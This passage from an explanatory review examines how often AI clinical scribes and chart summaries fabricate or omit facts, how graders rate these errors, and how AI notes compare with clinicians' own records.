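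Background speech did more damage, with 66.9% of the notes unsafe even at the lowest level Jiang and colleagues tested. One transcript of a conversation about ankle pain wrongly included a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin."

The experiment used role-played consultations, artificially added noise and one combination of speech recogniser and language model, so its percentages may not apply to working clinics. But the types of error it produced match those in real use. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review, found persistent errors in drug names, measurements, negation and left versus right across clinical settings. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) cites researchers who argue that scribe errors disproportionately affect people with speech or language disorders and people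 with non-native accents.

Some of the errors were introduced when a language model wrote the summary, not by faulty speech recognition. Scribe A recorded some planned tests as completed even though it received written transcripts. GPT-4 was working from written transcripts when it produced the 56 reversed facts, and from typed notes when it invented follow-up appointments for the UCSF patients.

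A summary can also repeat a false statement from its source. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested AI scribes from two vendors on simulated visits in which the interpreter made scripted mistakes. More than half of the mistakes reappeared in the notes. The scribes had accurately recorded what the interpreter said, so comparing the notes with the English part of the transcript would not reveal the mistakes.

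Earlier AI-written notes can pass on errors in the same way. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) studied this by adding synthetic AI-written content to hospital records that predate language models. Some of this content presented unsupported diagnoses in cautious wording, such as a list of possible explanations for a symptom. Other language models then repeated these diagnoses in their summaries, and standard automated measures did not detect them. The researchers have not yet tested frontier models or simulated AI notes accumulating over several rounds.

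### Gaps, templates and what is usual

When part of the source is missing, a model may fill the gap with something plausible. UCSF had removed identifying details from its notes, and 15 of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations, including the most dangerous, were guesses at the missing text. In that case, GPT-4 filled a redacted passage with a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. The physician who rated the errors gave this one 6 out of 7, for potential severe and permanent harm.

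Working hospital records do not have these redactions, so the 42% rate probably overstates how often GPT-4 would have hallucinated in practice. But real sources have other gaps, such as inaudible parts of a recording, and scribes sometimes fill them with guesses. The invented aspirin allergy and several of the invented names in the census appeared at such points. Fox and colleagues did not count the times a scribe left a blank or marked something as unknown, so it is unclear how often scribes guess when they encounter a gap. No one tested whether access to the patient's record would have prevented the guesses.

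The best evidence that empty template headings lead models to invent content comes from Asgari and colleagues, who revised a prompt to make the model omit any section the transcript did not cover. Major hallucinations fell from four to one across 25 notes. However, the researchers also changed the template and style instructions at the same time, and a difference of three errors could be due to chance. A later template-based method produced more major hallucinations than the revised prompt, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of empty headings either.

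The prescription study offers some indirect support. Most of the medication fabrications in *RxScribe Bench* were in the field for the drug's generic name, which was never printed on the prescription. The models had to infer it from their own knowledge and often got it wrong. Asking for information that the source lacks can therefore produce false entries. But the models were supposed to infer the missing name, whereas a scribe should leave an unsupported heading empty.

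How a system divides up its work can also affect the number of errors. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from each transcript before writing the note, there were 54 hallucinations across 25 notes, up from 9 when it wrote the notes directly. The experiment does not show why, but the short facts may have lost the context that had made their meaning clear.

The most common explanation for fabrication is that language models complete a text with whatever usually appears in similar texts. Piya and Beheshti cite earlier research that attributes unsupported statements to patterns learned in training, especially when the input is incomplete or ambiguous, but they do not test this explanation. This tendency would account for many of the fabrications in the UCSF summaries. GPT-4 added follow-up appointments and advice on when to return, which discharge documents often include,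 despite instructions not to include anything absent from the note.

For clinical summaries, this explanation is still a conjecture. It fits an invented follow-up appointment better than a patient called Gemzar, because Gemzar is not a common name. The scribe that wrote "Gemzar" worked from audio, so its speech recogniser may have misheard an unclear name. It also wrote nifedipine instead of ibuprofen and cetirizine instead of Cetraben, which could be due to either mishearing or a wrong guess by the language model. To tell which, researchers would need the scribe's internal transcript as well as its note. They could also replace a common detail in a written source with an unusual one and count how often the summary contains the common one instead.

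## Omissions and the judgement of what matters

Every summary leaves out most of its source by design, so a missing fact counts as an omission only if it was important. Anyone counting omissions must therefore first judge which facts were important.

Physicians who tested Epic's early chart summary for Kahl and colleagues complained that it left out important details and included irrelevant ones. One wrote that a summary failed to mention the patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes supplied to the model described it. Another objected that a summary for a patient having a colonoscopy listed bunions, chickenpox and infertility. Leaving out the transplant assessment was an error, but the colonoscopy summary would have been better without the bunions, which would belong in a summary for a foot surgeon.

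### Ways of judging salience

The simplest method is to ask clinicians, either after they have read a summary or through a checklist they write in advance. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) and *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) used checklists that two clinical experts had drawn up for 14 simulated clinic visits. A checklist stops reviewers from changing their standard once they have seen the note, but the result depends on how long the list is.

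*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the same group's audit of three scribes, shows how much lists of the facts that a complete note should contain can differ. The people who wrote the simulated consultations listed an average of 24.1 facts, while a language model working from the transcripts listed 42.4, including nearly all of the writers' facts. A note that contained exactly the writers' facts would therefore score 100% for coverage against their list and about 57% against the model's. Some of the model's extra facts were padding, but a later check found 13 important facts that the writers had missed, mostly advice on when to seek help and symptoms whose absence mattered.

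A written rubric grades the facts instead of just listing them. Fox and colleagues' rubric has three grades, and graders apply its tests in order:

1. If the next clinician would plausibly do something different because of the error, it is critical.
2. If the error removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk, it is also critical.
3. If it only makes the note weaker as a record, it is supporting.
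4. Otherwise it is peripheral.

The rubric grades a missing drug allergy as critical, a missing occupation as usually supporting, and missing small talk as peripheral. Graders who can't decide between two grades choose the lower one. Some negative findings are also critical. If a doctor judges chest pain to be muscular because the patient has no signs of heart trouble, the note needs to record the absence of those signs.

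*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) rates facts by their importance to diagnosis. The method covers the patient-history section of a visit note, which clinicians use to work out what might be wrong. GPT-4 lists the facts in the conversation and identifies those that the summary leaves out. It also lists up to ten possible diagnoses based on the conversation and grades how important each fact is to that list. A critical fact scores 1, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1.

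The model then groups the facts that support or count against each diagnosis, putting together those that point to the same process in the body. Each fact in a group of *n* facts scores 1/*n*. The penalty for leaving out a fact is the highest of its scores:

Penalty = max(importance score, 1/*n* for each group that contains the fact)

A summary's total penalty is the sum of these penalties. The 1/*n* term gives a fact more weight when fewer other facts support the same conclusion. If fever, headache and chills all point to inflammation, each scores one-third, because a doctor who reads about two of them can still suspect it. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only fact that supports a *Listeria* infection, it scores 1, even if it seemed unimportant on its own.

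In one example, a 49-year-old woman with heart failure has felt tired and dizzy for months. GPT-4's summary left out five facts.

| Omitted fact | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Her haemoglobin is low | 1.0 |
| Her heart function is slightly reduced | 0.5 |
| She has no shortness of breath or trouble lying flat | 0.1 |
| She travelled to Vermont | 0.1 |
| She ate two cheeseburgers on the trip | 0.1 |

The low haemoglobin, which could explain the tiredness, accounts for more than half of the 1.8 total. A simple count would have given it the same weight as the cheeseburgers. But the scores are only as good as the model's list of diagnoses. Schumacher and colleagues note that the trip to Vermont could be critical if a doctor suspected Lyme disease. The importance of the third fact, the absence of breathlessness, is also debatable. In a woman with heart failure and swollen legs, a doctor might rely on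 it when deciding how urgently to act, which would make it critical under Fox and colleagues' rubric.

A bigger weakness is that some important facts do not affect the diagnosis. A penicillin allergy has no bearing on whether a patient has pneumonia, so a method based on diagnosis could give it the lowest score. The same is true of a scan due in three months. The method therefore suits a patient's history better than a discharge summary, where much of the important content concerns treatment and follow-up.

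Schumacher and colleagues' eight language models also ranked in the same order whether the researchers counted omissions or added up weighted penalties. Weighting is more useful for judging a single note, where one serious gap can matter more than five trivial ones.

### How far graders agree

Schumacher and colleagues asked three doctors to check GPT-4's work on 330 facts. The doctors agreed with it 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on how important the fact was. But they saw GPT-4's importance grade before giving their own, so the higher figure may partly reflect a tendency to accept the grade they were shown. Lin and colleagues cite research in which language models' judgements of relevance often differed from physicians'.

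Models also disagree with each other. Fox and colleagues had two generations of one developer's model grade the same 171 details without a rubric. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, which sounds respectable, but with only three grades to choose from they would often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

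A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two models had a kappa of 0.177, which implies they would have agreed about 59% of the time by chance. When they disagreed, one model usually graded the detail as more important. It graded as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other graded as supporting.

Two models using the written rubric reached a kappa of 0.662. These models also came from different developers and graded a larger set of 683 details, so the rubric was not the only change. When Fox and colleagues applied the rubric to a comparison designed like the first one, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56. The rubric therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement.

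Better agreement does not show that the grades are right. One model graded 51% of 472 details as critical without the rubric and 64% with it, so the rubric made grading harsher as well as more consistent. The clinician checks were small. In one, an independent clinician gave the expected grade to 9 of 12 findings and was one grade away on the other three.

A physician co-author also reviewed ten facts that a model had graded as critical. He confirmed one as critical in a quick blind review and six after reconsidering them with more context, though he thought all ten were clinically material. In this small sample, the physician and the model agreed more on whether a fact mattered than on how much.

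### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Even when graders agree that a fact is important, they may disagree about whether it is missing, because clinical notes repeat information. Fox and colleagues traced 1,791 facts through a set of corrected notes and found 32% of them in more than one place. To build test cases, they tried to delete individual facts completely. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The rest failed mostly because some mention of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

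Sometimes a summary includes only part of a fact, for example recording a patient's pain but not that it was severe. Schumacher and colleagues count any partial loss as an omission, so their method penalised a summary that mentioned a patient's low-salt diet but not which foods she was avoiding. Most readers would call leaving out the foods brevity, but omitting the severity of pain is more serious because it could change how quickly someone acts.

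An omission is harder to classify when the note states the missing finding in full elsewhere. In one of Fox and colleagues' test notes, a critical finding is missing from the examination section, which now reads as normal, but the doctor's impression further down still cites it. A coverage score would count the finding as present, and anyone who reads the whole note will see it, but a reader who looks only at the examination section may conclude that the doctor found nothing wrong.

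In 55 of the 61 test notes where a deleted fact was still mentioned elsewhere, the surviving mention was under a different heading. In 37 of the 61, it was in the assessment or plan, so a careful reader would probably still find it. It makes sense to treat these facts as misplaced rather than missing, and to grade them by where the next reader is likely to look. An allergy recorded in the history of the illness but not in the allergy list can still lead to a dangerous prescription.

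### How often summaries leave things out

Ten physicians gave Kahl and colleagues written comments on 147 chart summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments and found 46 about missing information, five about hallucinations or other errors, and 71 that were positive. Another 27 concerned technical constraints, mainly the limit on how much text the tool could take in. The counts cover only what physicians chose to mention, because nobody systematically checked each summary against the record.

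Kahl and colleagues think that using one prompt for every specialty contributed to the omissions. One physician wondered whether the model was biased against including women's symptoms, after a summary left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual syndrome, even though the patient had changed medication for it. A single case can't establish such a bias, but the total number of omissions isn't enough to rule it out, because a model could leave out few facts overall and still repeatedly leave out the same kind.

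Audits of visit notes also found more omissions than other errors. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues had medical residents act out scripts based on 11 real consultations and then look for errors in the draft notes. Anderson and colleagues played five AI scribes recordings of their 14 simulated visits, and Kernberg and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 transcripts and a one-line instruction.

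| Audit | System | Notes | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Two commercial scribes | 44 | 83% for one, 54% for the other |
| Anderson and colleagues | Four commercial scribes and a free one | 70 | 76.3% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | 42 | 86.3% |

The last two audits used the same visits and checklists, so neither independently confirms the other. Checklists also make omissions easier to find than additions, because every item missing from the note counts as an error, while an addition counts only if a reviewer notices it. All three audits tested systems from early 2025 or before.

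The gaps were also unpredictable. Only 35.8% of Anderson and colleagues' checklist items appeared correctly in the notes from all five scribes. When Kernberg and colleagues ran the same transcript through ChatGPT-4 three times, 53% of the items were correct in all three notes. A clinician can't easily learn where to look for gaps that change from one draft to the next.

Omissions do not always far outnumber other errors. At UCSF, Williams and colleagues found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's emergency summaries and hallucinations in 42%. When Menz and colleagues tested a scribe with video as well as sound, it made 36 wrong entries and 10 omissions.

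In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic's IP Insights across Mount Sinai's seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries and drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science describes this as cherry-picking the patient's history.

The 5.8% figure is not an omission rate. Hospital notes repeat one another, so a small selection could contain most of the salient facts, but the summary would miss any fact recorded only in the unread notes. When the researchers used the tool to generate 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Some of the differences may have been errors, but the result suggests that the tool did not include the same facts each time.

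### Whether omissions are the greater danger

Kahl and colleagues suggest that omissions may threaten the accuracy and usefulness of AI summaries more than hallucinations do, partly because most studies find more of them. Biro and colleagues add that omissions may be harder to catch, because the clinician has to remember what is missing rather than recognise a false statement in the text. The evidence that omissions are harder to catch is mixed. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other planted errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

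In the 450 notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, omissions were typically less serious than hallucinations, but major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Doctors classed 286 of the 1,712 omissions (16.7%) as major, compared with 84 of the hallucinations (44%).

The share of omissions graded major is a poor guide to danger because it falls as reviewers count more minor omissions, even if the number of major ones stays the same. Asgari and colleagues counted transcript sentences that were missing from the note, and leaving out many of the sentences in a conversation would change little. The number of major omissions is more informative, though it may be too high if several missing sentences expressed the same fact.

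Anderson and colleagues offer a more direct comparison because two clinicians rated every error on the same scale of potential harm. Omissions made up 76.3% of all errors and were involved in 9 of the 13 errors (69%) that could have caused severe harm or death. On this scale, omissions were about as likely to be severe as other errors, although 13 cases are too few to detect a modest difference.

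The severe cases show how similar omissions and distortions can be. In a simulated diabetic emergency, the doctor observed that the patient was lethargic, a sign of altered mental state. One scribe left this out, and another wrote that the patient was alert. A reader of either note could miss how ill the patient was. The only error rated as potentially fatal was mainly a distortion. A doctor had ordered immediate admission and antibiotics for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The scribe wrote that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection. It also left out the drug and dose.

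Ratings like these cannot show what the next clinician would do. A doctor who finds no mention of allergies in a note may ask the patient or check the allergy list elsewhere in the record, and recover the missing fact. A false statement gives the doctor less reason to ask. But readers can also take an omission to mean there is nothing to report. Menz and colleagues' scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "no known allergies". This counts as wrong content, but a blank space could have misled a reader in the same way.

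Raters who already know the patient may also underestimate how much an omission matters, because they can fill in the missing detail from memory and the family doctor who receives the summary cannot. In a hospital pilot described by epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians gave safety feedback on 100 AI-written discharge summaries. They reported missing information in 25% and invented content in 2%, but rated 88% as having no potential for harm. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, and TechTarget reports that two independent investigators then judged that it posed no risk.

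Fabrications in chart summaries may also seem rare because of how researchers looked for them. In Kahl and colleagues' study, physicians mentioned five hallucinations or errors in 147 summaries. At Mount Sinai, software that checked each claim flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven per summary. The tools were different, and researchers validated the software against physicians on only five summaries, but the gap is too large to safely infer from physicians' comments that fabrications are rare.

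Fox and colleagues think that their census of scribe notes probably undercounts omissions. Most of the confirmed errors were wrong or invented content, but the models that reviewed the alleged errors confirmed 24.6% of the alleged fabrications and only 6.1% of the alleged omissions.

For visit notes, the evidence suggests that omissions account for more of the serious errors than false claims do, mainly because there are so many omissions. This is less certain for chart summaries. To settle it, researchers would need to search the whole record, including notes the tool never read, and grade missing facts and false claims on the same scale of harm.

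## How faithful clinicians' own notes and summaries are

Clinicians' own notes, which researchers often use as the baseline for judging AI summaries, also contain false statements and leave out important facts. To measure these errors, researchers need evidence of the consultation that is independent of the clinician who wrote the note, such as a recording.

### Notes checked against recordings and observers

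Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, sent actors posing as patients to make unannounced visits to 36 physicians in the health system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and secretly record them. The 105 resulting notes contained 636 errors, or about six each. Physicians had left out 455 findings and written down 181 that never took place, and 90% of the notes had at least one error. The errors also tended to raise the bill. The notes justified a billing category called level 4 for 40 visits, but the recordings justified it for only 23.

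Payment rules may explain some of the false entries. In 1995 the US government began tying payment to what physicians documented, and electronic records later made it easy to insert standard text. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) examined the physical examination and the list of symptoms the doctor asked about, the two parts of an emergency note where such text is common. Observers followed nine emergency medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) through 180 visits at two hospitals. The residents thought the researchers were timing their work.

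In the typical note, the doctor claimed to have asked about symptoms in 14 body systems, but the recording supported five. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of all the systems that the notes listed as discussed, or 54.2% if the stock phrase "all other systems negative" isn't counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the documented examinations that they could verify. Some of the unconfirmed examinations may still have taken place, because the observers followed the residents, and a supervising physician could also have examined the patient and edited the note.

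Most of the unsupported examinations were of body parts that had little to do with the visit. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of those areas (5%), compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat (82%). Human scribes, who helped with about half of the notes, made little difference to accuracy.

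A different VA team (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) filmed 49 primary care visits with real patients for *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. Only 15 notes fully covered the medical issues the patient had raised. Psychological and social issues appeared in 92% of notes when the clinician brought them up and 45% when the patient did. The notes still averaged 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy on a rating scale that many AI studies also use, so a good score on that scale doesn't rule out a lot of unsupported content.

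On surgical ward rounds, the most junior doctor usually takes notes while a senior colleague talks to the patient. In *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 of these conversations at two Australian hospitals. They classed 1,230 points as major, meaning that omitting them would probably affect the patient's progress or delay discharge. The notes recorded 67.6% of these points correctly, omitted 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. Accuracy ranged from 35.5% for one intern to 88.9% for another, and experience did not explain the difference. Everyone knew they were being filmed, so notes from ordinary rounds may be worse.

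Some of the interns' errors closely resemble the distortions in AI notes. One patient said "I still feel nauseous", but the note said she "denies nausea or vomiting". A surgeon wanted to remove a urinary catheter because of the infection risk, but the note said it should stay in. Another note listed a procedure as planned for that day when the patient had undergone it the day before.

Older studies found that clinicians recorded some kinds of care much more reliably than others. One such study, in the review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, compared medical records with audio recordings. The records included 83% of blood pressure measurements, but only 31% of smoking advice and 29% of alcohol counselling. Doctors almost never recorded smoking advice they had not given.

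### Copied and pre-filled text

Electronic records let a clinician copy yesterday's note and edit it, which saves time but can carry errors forward. Treloar and colleagues list copying among the likely causes of inaccurate ward notes and cite research linking it to diagnostic errors. They suggest that it could make notes less accurate as a stay goes on, but their analysis found no significant effect of length of stay on how accurately interns recorded major points. None of the four studies that recorded visits traced false statements to earlier notes, so they cannot show how many errors came from copying.

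The studies offer somewhat better evidence about templates, which insert ready-made text such as a list of normal examination findings. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues consider templates a likely source of the unverifiable content in their notes. The emergency study fits this explanation, because a doctor treating stomach pain has little reason to check a pre-filled line about the ears. But a doctor who types "ears normal" out of habit would produce the same pattern.

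Copying also makes it harder to check an AI summary against the record. If clinicians copy a mistaken diagnosis through ten daily notes, a reviewer checking the summary will find ten notes that support it, although only one person made the diagnosis.

### An audit of clinicians' reference notes

Public collections of consultations often pair each transcript with a clinician's note, and researchers commonly score AI notes against these reference notes. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes against their transcripts, 53 from PriMock57 (UK consultations with actors) and 45 from ACI-Bench (American clinic visits). Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, with an average of 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

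The PriMock57 notes had 1,030 discrepancies, including minor ones, and 574 of these (56%) were missing facts. The next most common were plain errors, followed by claims that made a clinician's guess sound certain. For example, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The audit graded 345 of the discrepancies as critical.

Language models audited the notes. They were told to accept valid paraphrases, but they still applied a stricter standard than most clinicians would, because they checked whether the note kept the facts in the transcript. A good short note can omit some of those facts, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that every note was bad. The critical grades are especially uncertain, because the team's physician at first seldom agreed when a model gave one.

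The 10.7 discrepancies per human note are also not comparable with the roughly one finding per note in the census of AI scribes, because the census used a much more lenient standard.

The audit shows that clinicians' notes are a poor standard for grading AI notes. If the clinician left out a symptom, an AI note that correctly includes it can lose marks for adding something, while an AI note that also leaves it out loses none.

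### AI and human versions of the same document

For a fairer comparison, researchers have clinicians and AI systems summarise the same material, then ask other clinicians to rate both versions without knowing who wrote which.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared the hospital course summaries physicians had written for 100 general medicine admissions at New York University's hospitals with versions generated by an early Epic tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each version. They changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the physicians' versions.

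Senior physicians then compared the edited pairs and found the AI versions more complete but more prone to confabulation (invented or wrong content). The physician's version had less confabulation in 52 of 200 ratings, the AI version had less in 19, and the other 129 were ties. Most of the differences were slight. The AI drafts needed less editing but ended up with more false statements, so the amount of editing is a poor measure of faithfulness.

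Small and colleagues attribute many of the AI errors to the order of events. The tool summarised individual notes and then summarised those summaries, so that a whole stay would fit into the models' limited input. Newer models do not need this workaround.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested an Epic tool that used a newer model, GPT-4o, on 292 discharges in the Netherlands from one week in April 2025. Nobody edited the AI summaries. Two clinicians rated the AI and physician summaries for each discharge, and both versions had a median total of 14 out of 15. The AI summaries scored lower on completeness and higher on conciseness. Both raters said they would trust the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%. Both rejected nine AI summaries and no physician summaries. Among the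 20 least complete AI summaries, ten lacked part of the clinical course and nine lacked part of the management plan.

The Dutch raters reported no hallucinations, but they could not see the patients' records. They could have spotted an invented statement only if it was implausible or conflicted with the other version. A fact missing from both versions would have been almost impossible to notice.

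Raters did have the full source in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*. Seven UK general practitioners (GPs) wrote 70 simulated patient records, and each then summarised ten that colleagues had written. GPT-4 summarised all 70. On average, raters gave the GPs' summaries 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's 7.00. In their comments, they identified 12 inaccuracies in the GPs' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's. GPT-4 was less likely to leave out important information but much more likely to include unnecessary detail. However, raters correctly guessed the author about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the scores.

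Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared AI-written and physician-written notes for 97 recorded outpatient visits. The team included employees of Suki, which sells the AI scribe they tested. One physician in each of five specialties wrote the human notes from the recordings and transcripts, so the physicians and the scribe had the same source. Reviewers, who could also consult the recordings, found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. They rated the AI notes as less accurate and less succinct but more thorough, and preferred them overall by 47% to 39%.

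The physicians who wrote these notes had never met the patients, so the 20% figure is not a baseline for ordinary practice. They could not record examination findings from memory, but they had no other patients waiting.

AI scribes wrote worse notes than clinicians in a VA study led by Ashok Reddy, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Eleven AI scribes and 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty blinded raters scored the human notes higher in all five cases. On a 50-point scale, human notes for a back pain case averaged 43.8 and AI notes averaged 20.3, The Hospitalist reported. The gap was much smaller for a heart failure case, at 38.4 for humans and 32.8 for AI, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation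 falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

Some of the recordings were difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, speakers had accents in two of the five visits, the room was noisy in one, and people wore face masks in one. The human note-takers heard the same recordings as the scribes but, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, did not work under the constraints of a real clinic.

Those working conditions may help explain why AI notes scored higher than human notes in the small outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*. The human notes in that trial came from ordinary practice and averaged 3.94 out of 5 for thoroughness, compared with 4.56 for the AI notes. The two studies also used different products and recordings, so working conditions are only one possible reason.

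Notes can also receive high overall ratings despite containing invented content. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*, a review, describes an earlier comparison in which ChatGPT's notes scored higher than typed or dictated ones, although 4 of the 11 ChatGPT notes contained fictitious elements. The scale may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two raters used it to score 220 emergency notes, and their scores were almost unrelated.

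Length may explain much of the disagreement about completeness. In New York, the AI drafts were longer than the physicians' versions (282 words against 226 on average), and raters found them more complete even after editing. In the Netherlands, the AI drafts were shorter (124 words against 204), and raters found them less complete. The New York tool let users choose a preferred length, so whether AI omits more than clinicians may depend partly on that setting.

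The results for false statements are less favourable to AI. Physicians did better in New York and in the study by Palm and colleagues, and the two did about equally well in the UK. The Dutch raters scored the two similarly for correctness, but they had no source to check against.

### From "no worse than clinicians" to "acceptable"

Comparing AI with clinicians makes sense because a hospital that rejects an AI tool still relies on notes like those from the Australian wards, which were missing more than a quarter of the major points. GPs in the UK study took a median of just over seven minutes to read a record before summarising it, and a standard GP appointment lasts ten. The researchers suggest that AI may therefore be worth using even if it only matches doctors' performance, because doctors could spend the time they save with patients.

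This argument assumes that clinicians' notes are good enough to serve as a standard, but Weiner, Wang and colleagues concluded that nobody should assume the medical record reflects the care delivered. An average can also be a misleading target when clinicians vary so much. A tool that recorded 67.6% of major points would match the average on the Australian wards, but it would leave patients of the best intern, who recorded 88.9%, with clearly less complete records.

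The time limit in the New York study makes it harder to tell whether AI summaries are no worse than physicians' own. Residents had three minutes to edit a hospital course for a patient they had not treated. With more time, they might have removed more false statements from the AI drafts or filled more gaps in the physicians' versions. Small and colleagues set the limit to imitate a busy ward, which is reasonable, but the result applies only to people who work at that speed. A hospital would learn more by comparing its clinicians' usual notes with AI notes those clinicians edited during normal work.

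A tie in the ratings may also mean that the raters could not detect the errors. The New York raters had ten minutes to review the record of a four- to eight-day stay. The UK GPs needed seven minutes just to read ten simulated consultation notes. Raters who have not read the whole source will miss some omissions, which helps whichever version leaves out more. The lack of a statistically significant difference also does not show that the versions are equal, especially when most scores are close to the maximum, as they were in the Netherlands.

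Clinicians and AI systems make different mistakes, so equal error rates would not mean equal harm. Many of the emergency doctors' unsupported entries described normal findings in parts of the body that had little to do with the visit. Such entries are still false and may inflate the bill, but they are less likely to change treatment than a wrong dose or an invented drug allergy, both of which Fox and colleagues found in AI notes. Clinicians can also make errors that bear directly on treatment, as the Australian interns did when they reversed treatment instructions. None of these comparisons graded individual AI and human errors on a common scale of harm, so they cannot show whether AI or human authors are safer.

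Errors by different clinicians are also fairly independent of one another, whereas everyone who uses the same software is exposed to the same flaws. Suppose each doctor overlooks 1% of drug allergies at random. The chance that two doctors both miss a particular patient's allergy is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose a product also misses 1% of allergies, but always those recorded only in nurses' notes. A second summary from the same product will miss the same allergies, so the chance of two misses is still 1 in 100 and the second summary adds no protection.

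A flaw in Epic's chart summaries can also spread widely, because more than 300 healthcare organisations use them. A hospital may have little control over how such tools work. In the Dutch study, Epic chose the model and wrote the prompt, which Mehri and colleagues could not publish.

Comparisons of a few hundred summaries can easily miss a flaw like this. As a rule of thumb, if an error does not occur in *n* independent cases, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the 292 Dutch summaries, that limit is about 1%, even if the raters would have recognised every instance. The hospital discharged 1,065 patients in the week of the study, so an error that never appeared in the sample could still affect up to about 11 patients a week.

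Shared software has an advantage over a changing group of interns because a single correction can reach every user. After the New York study, Small and colleagues worked with Epic to add citations to the drafts so that physicians could check facts more quickly. But someone has to notice a flaw before anyone can correct it, and a rare one may look like an isolated mistake at each hospital where it occurs.

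## Why published error rates disagree

Published error rates for AI summaries differ partly because the systems differ and partly because researchers count errors differently. Asgari and colleagues reported hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, while Williams and colleagues reported them in 42% of GPT-4's emergency summaries. Rates can be far apart even when the unit is the same. Physicians in the hospital pilot reported invented content in only 2% of 100 AI-written discharge summaries. The pilot used a newer model (Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*), which probably explains some of that gap. But changing the counting method can also move the rate for the same summaries by tens of percentage points.

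Researchers have not settled on a common method for measuring errors. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of AI-written clinical summaries. Half analysed errors, but their definitions and methods varied widely. *Validating Digital Scribes* (Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues, 2026), a review of scribe studies, found none that used an established, published framework.

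### Sentences, claims and notes

The same summaries have a much lower error rate per sentence than per note, because a single bad sentence is enough to put a note in the error column. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and errors fall independently, the share of notes with at least one is:

Share of notes = 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^*n*

Here *n* is the number of sentences in a note. The result is 14% for a note of 10 sentences, 36% for one of 30 and 59% for one of 60, so a product that writes longer notes has a higher error rate per note even if its sentences are just as reliable.

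Real errors cluster, so the true share would be lower than 36%. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, one rejected version of the system put 54 of the 191 hallucinations into 25 of the 450 notes. In the census of three scribes by Fox and colleagues, most notes had no confirmed error, but one had 18. If the 618 findings had fallen at random across the 565 notes, about two-thirds of the notes would have had at least one, but only 31.3% did. Much of that difference comes from double counting, but even the estimated 265 distinct errors would have appeared in 37% of the notes if spread at random.

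Rates per claim can mislead in the same way. The software that checked Mount Sinai's chart summaries flagged 11.79% of claims, and the summaries averaged about 57 claims each. If the flags had fallen independently, nearly every summary would have had at least one. A hospital could then report the same results as errors in 12% of claims or in close to 100% of summaries.

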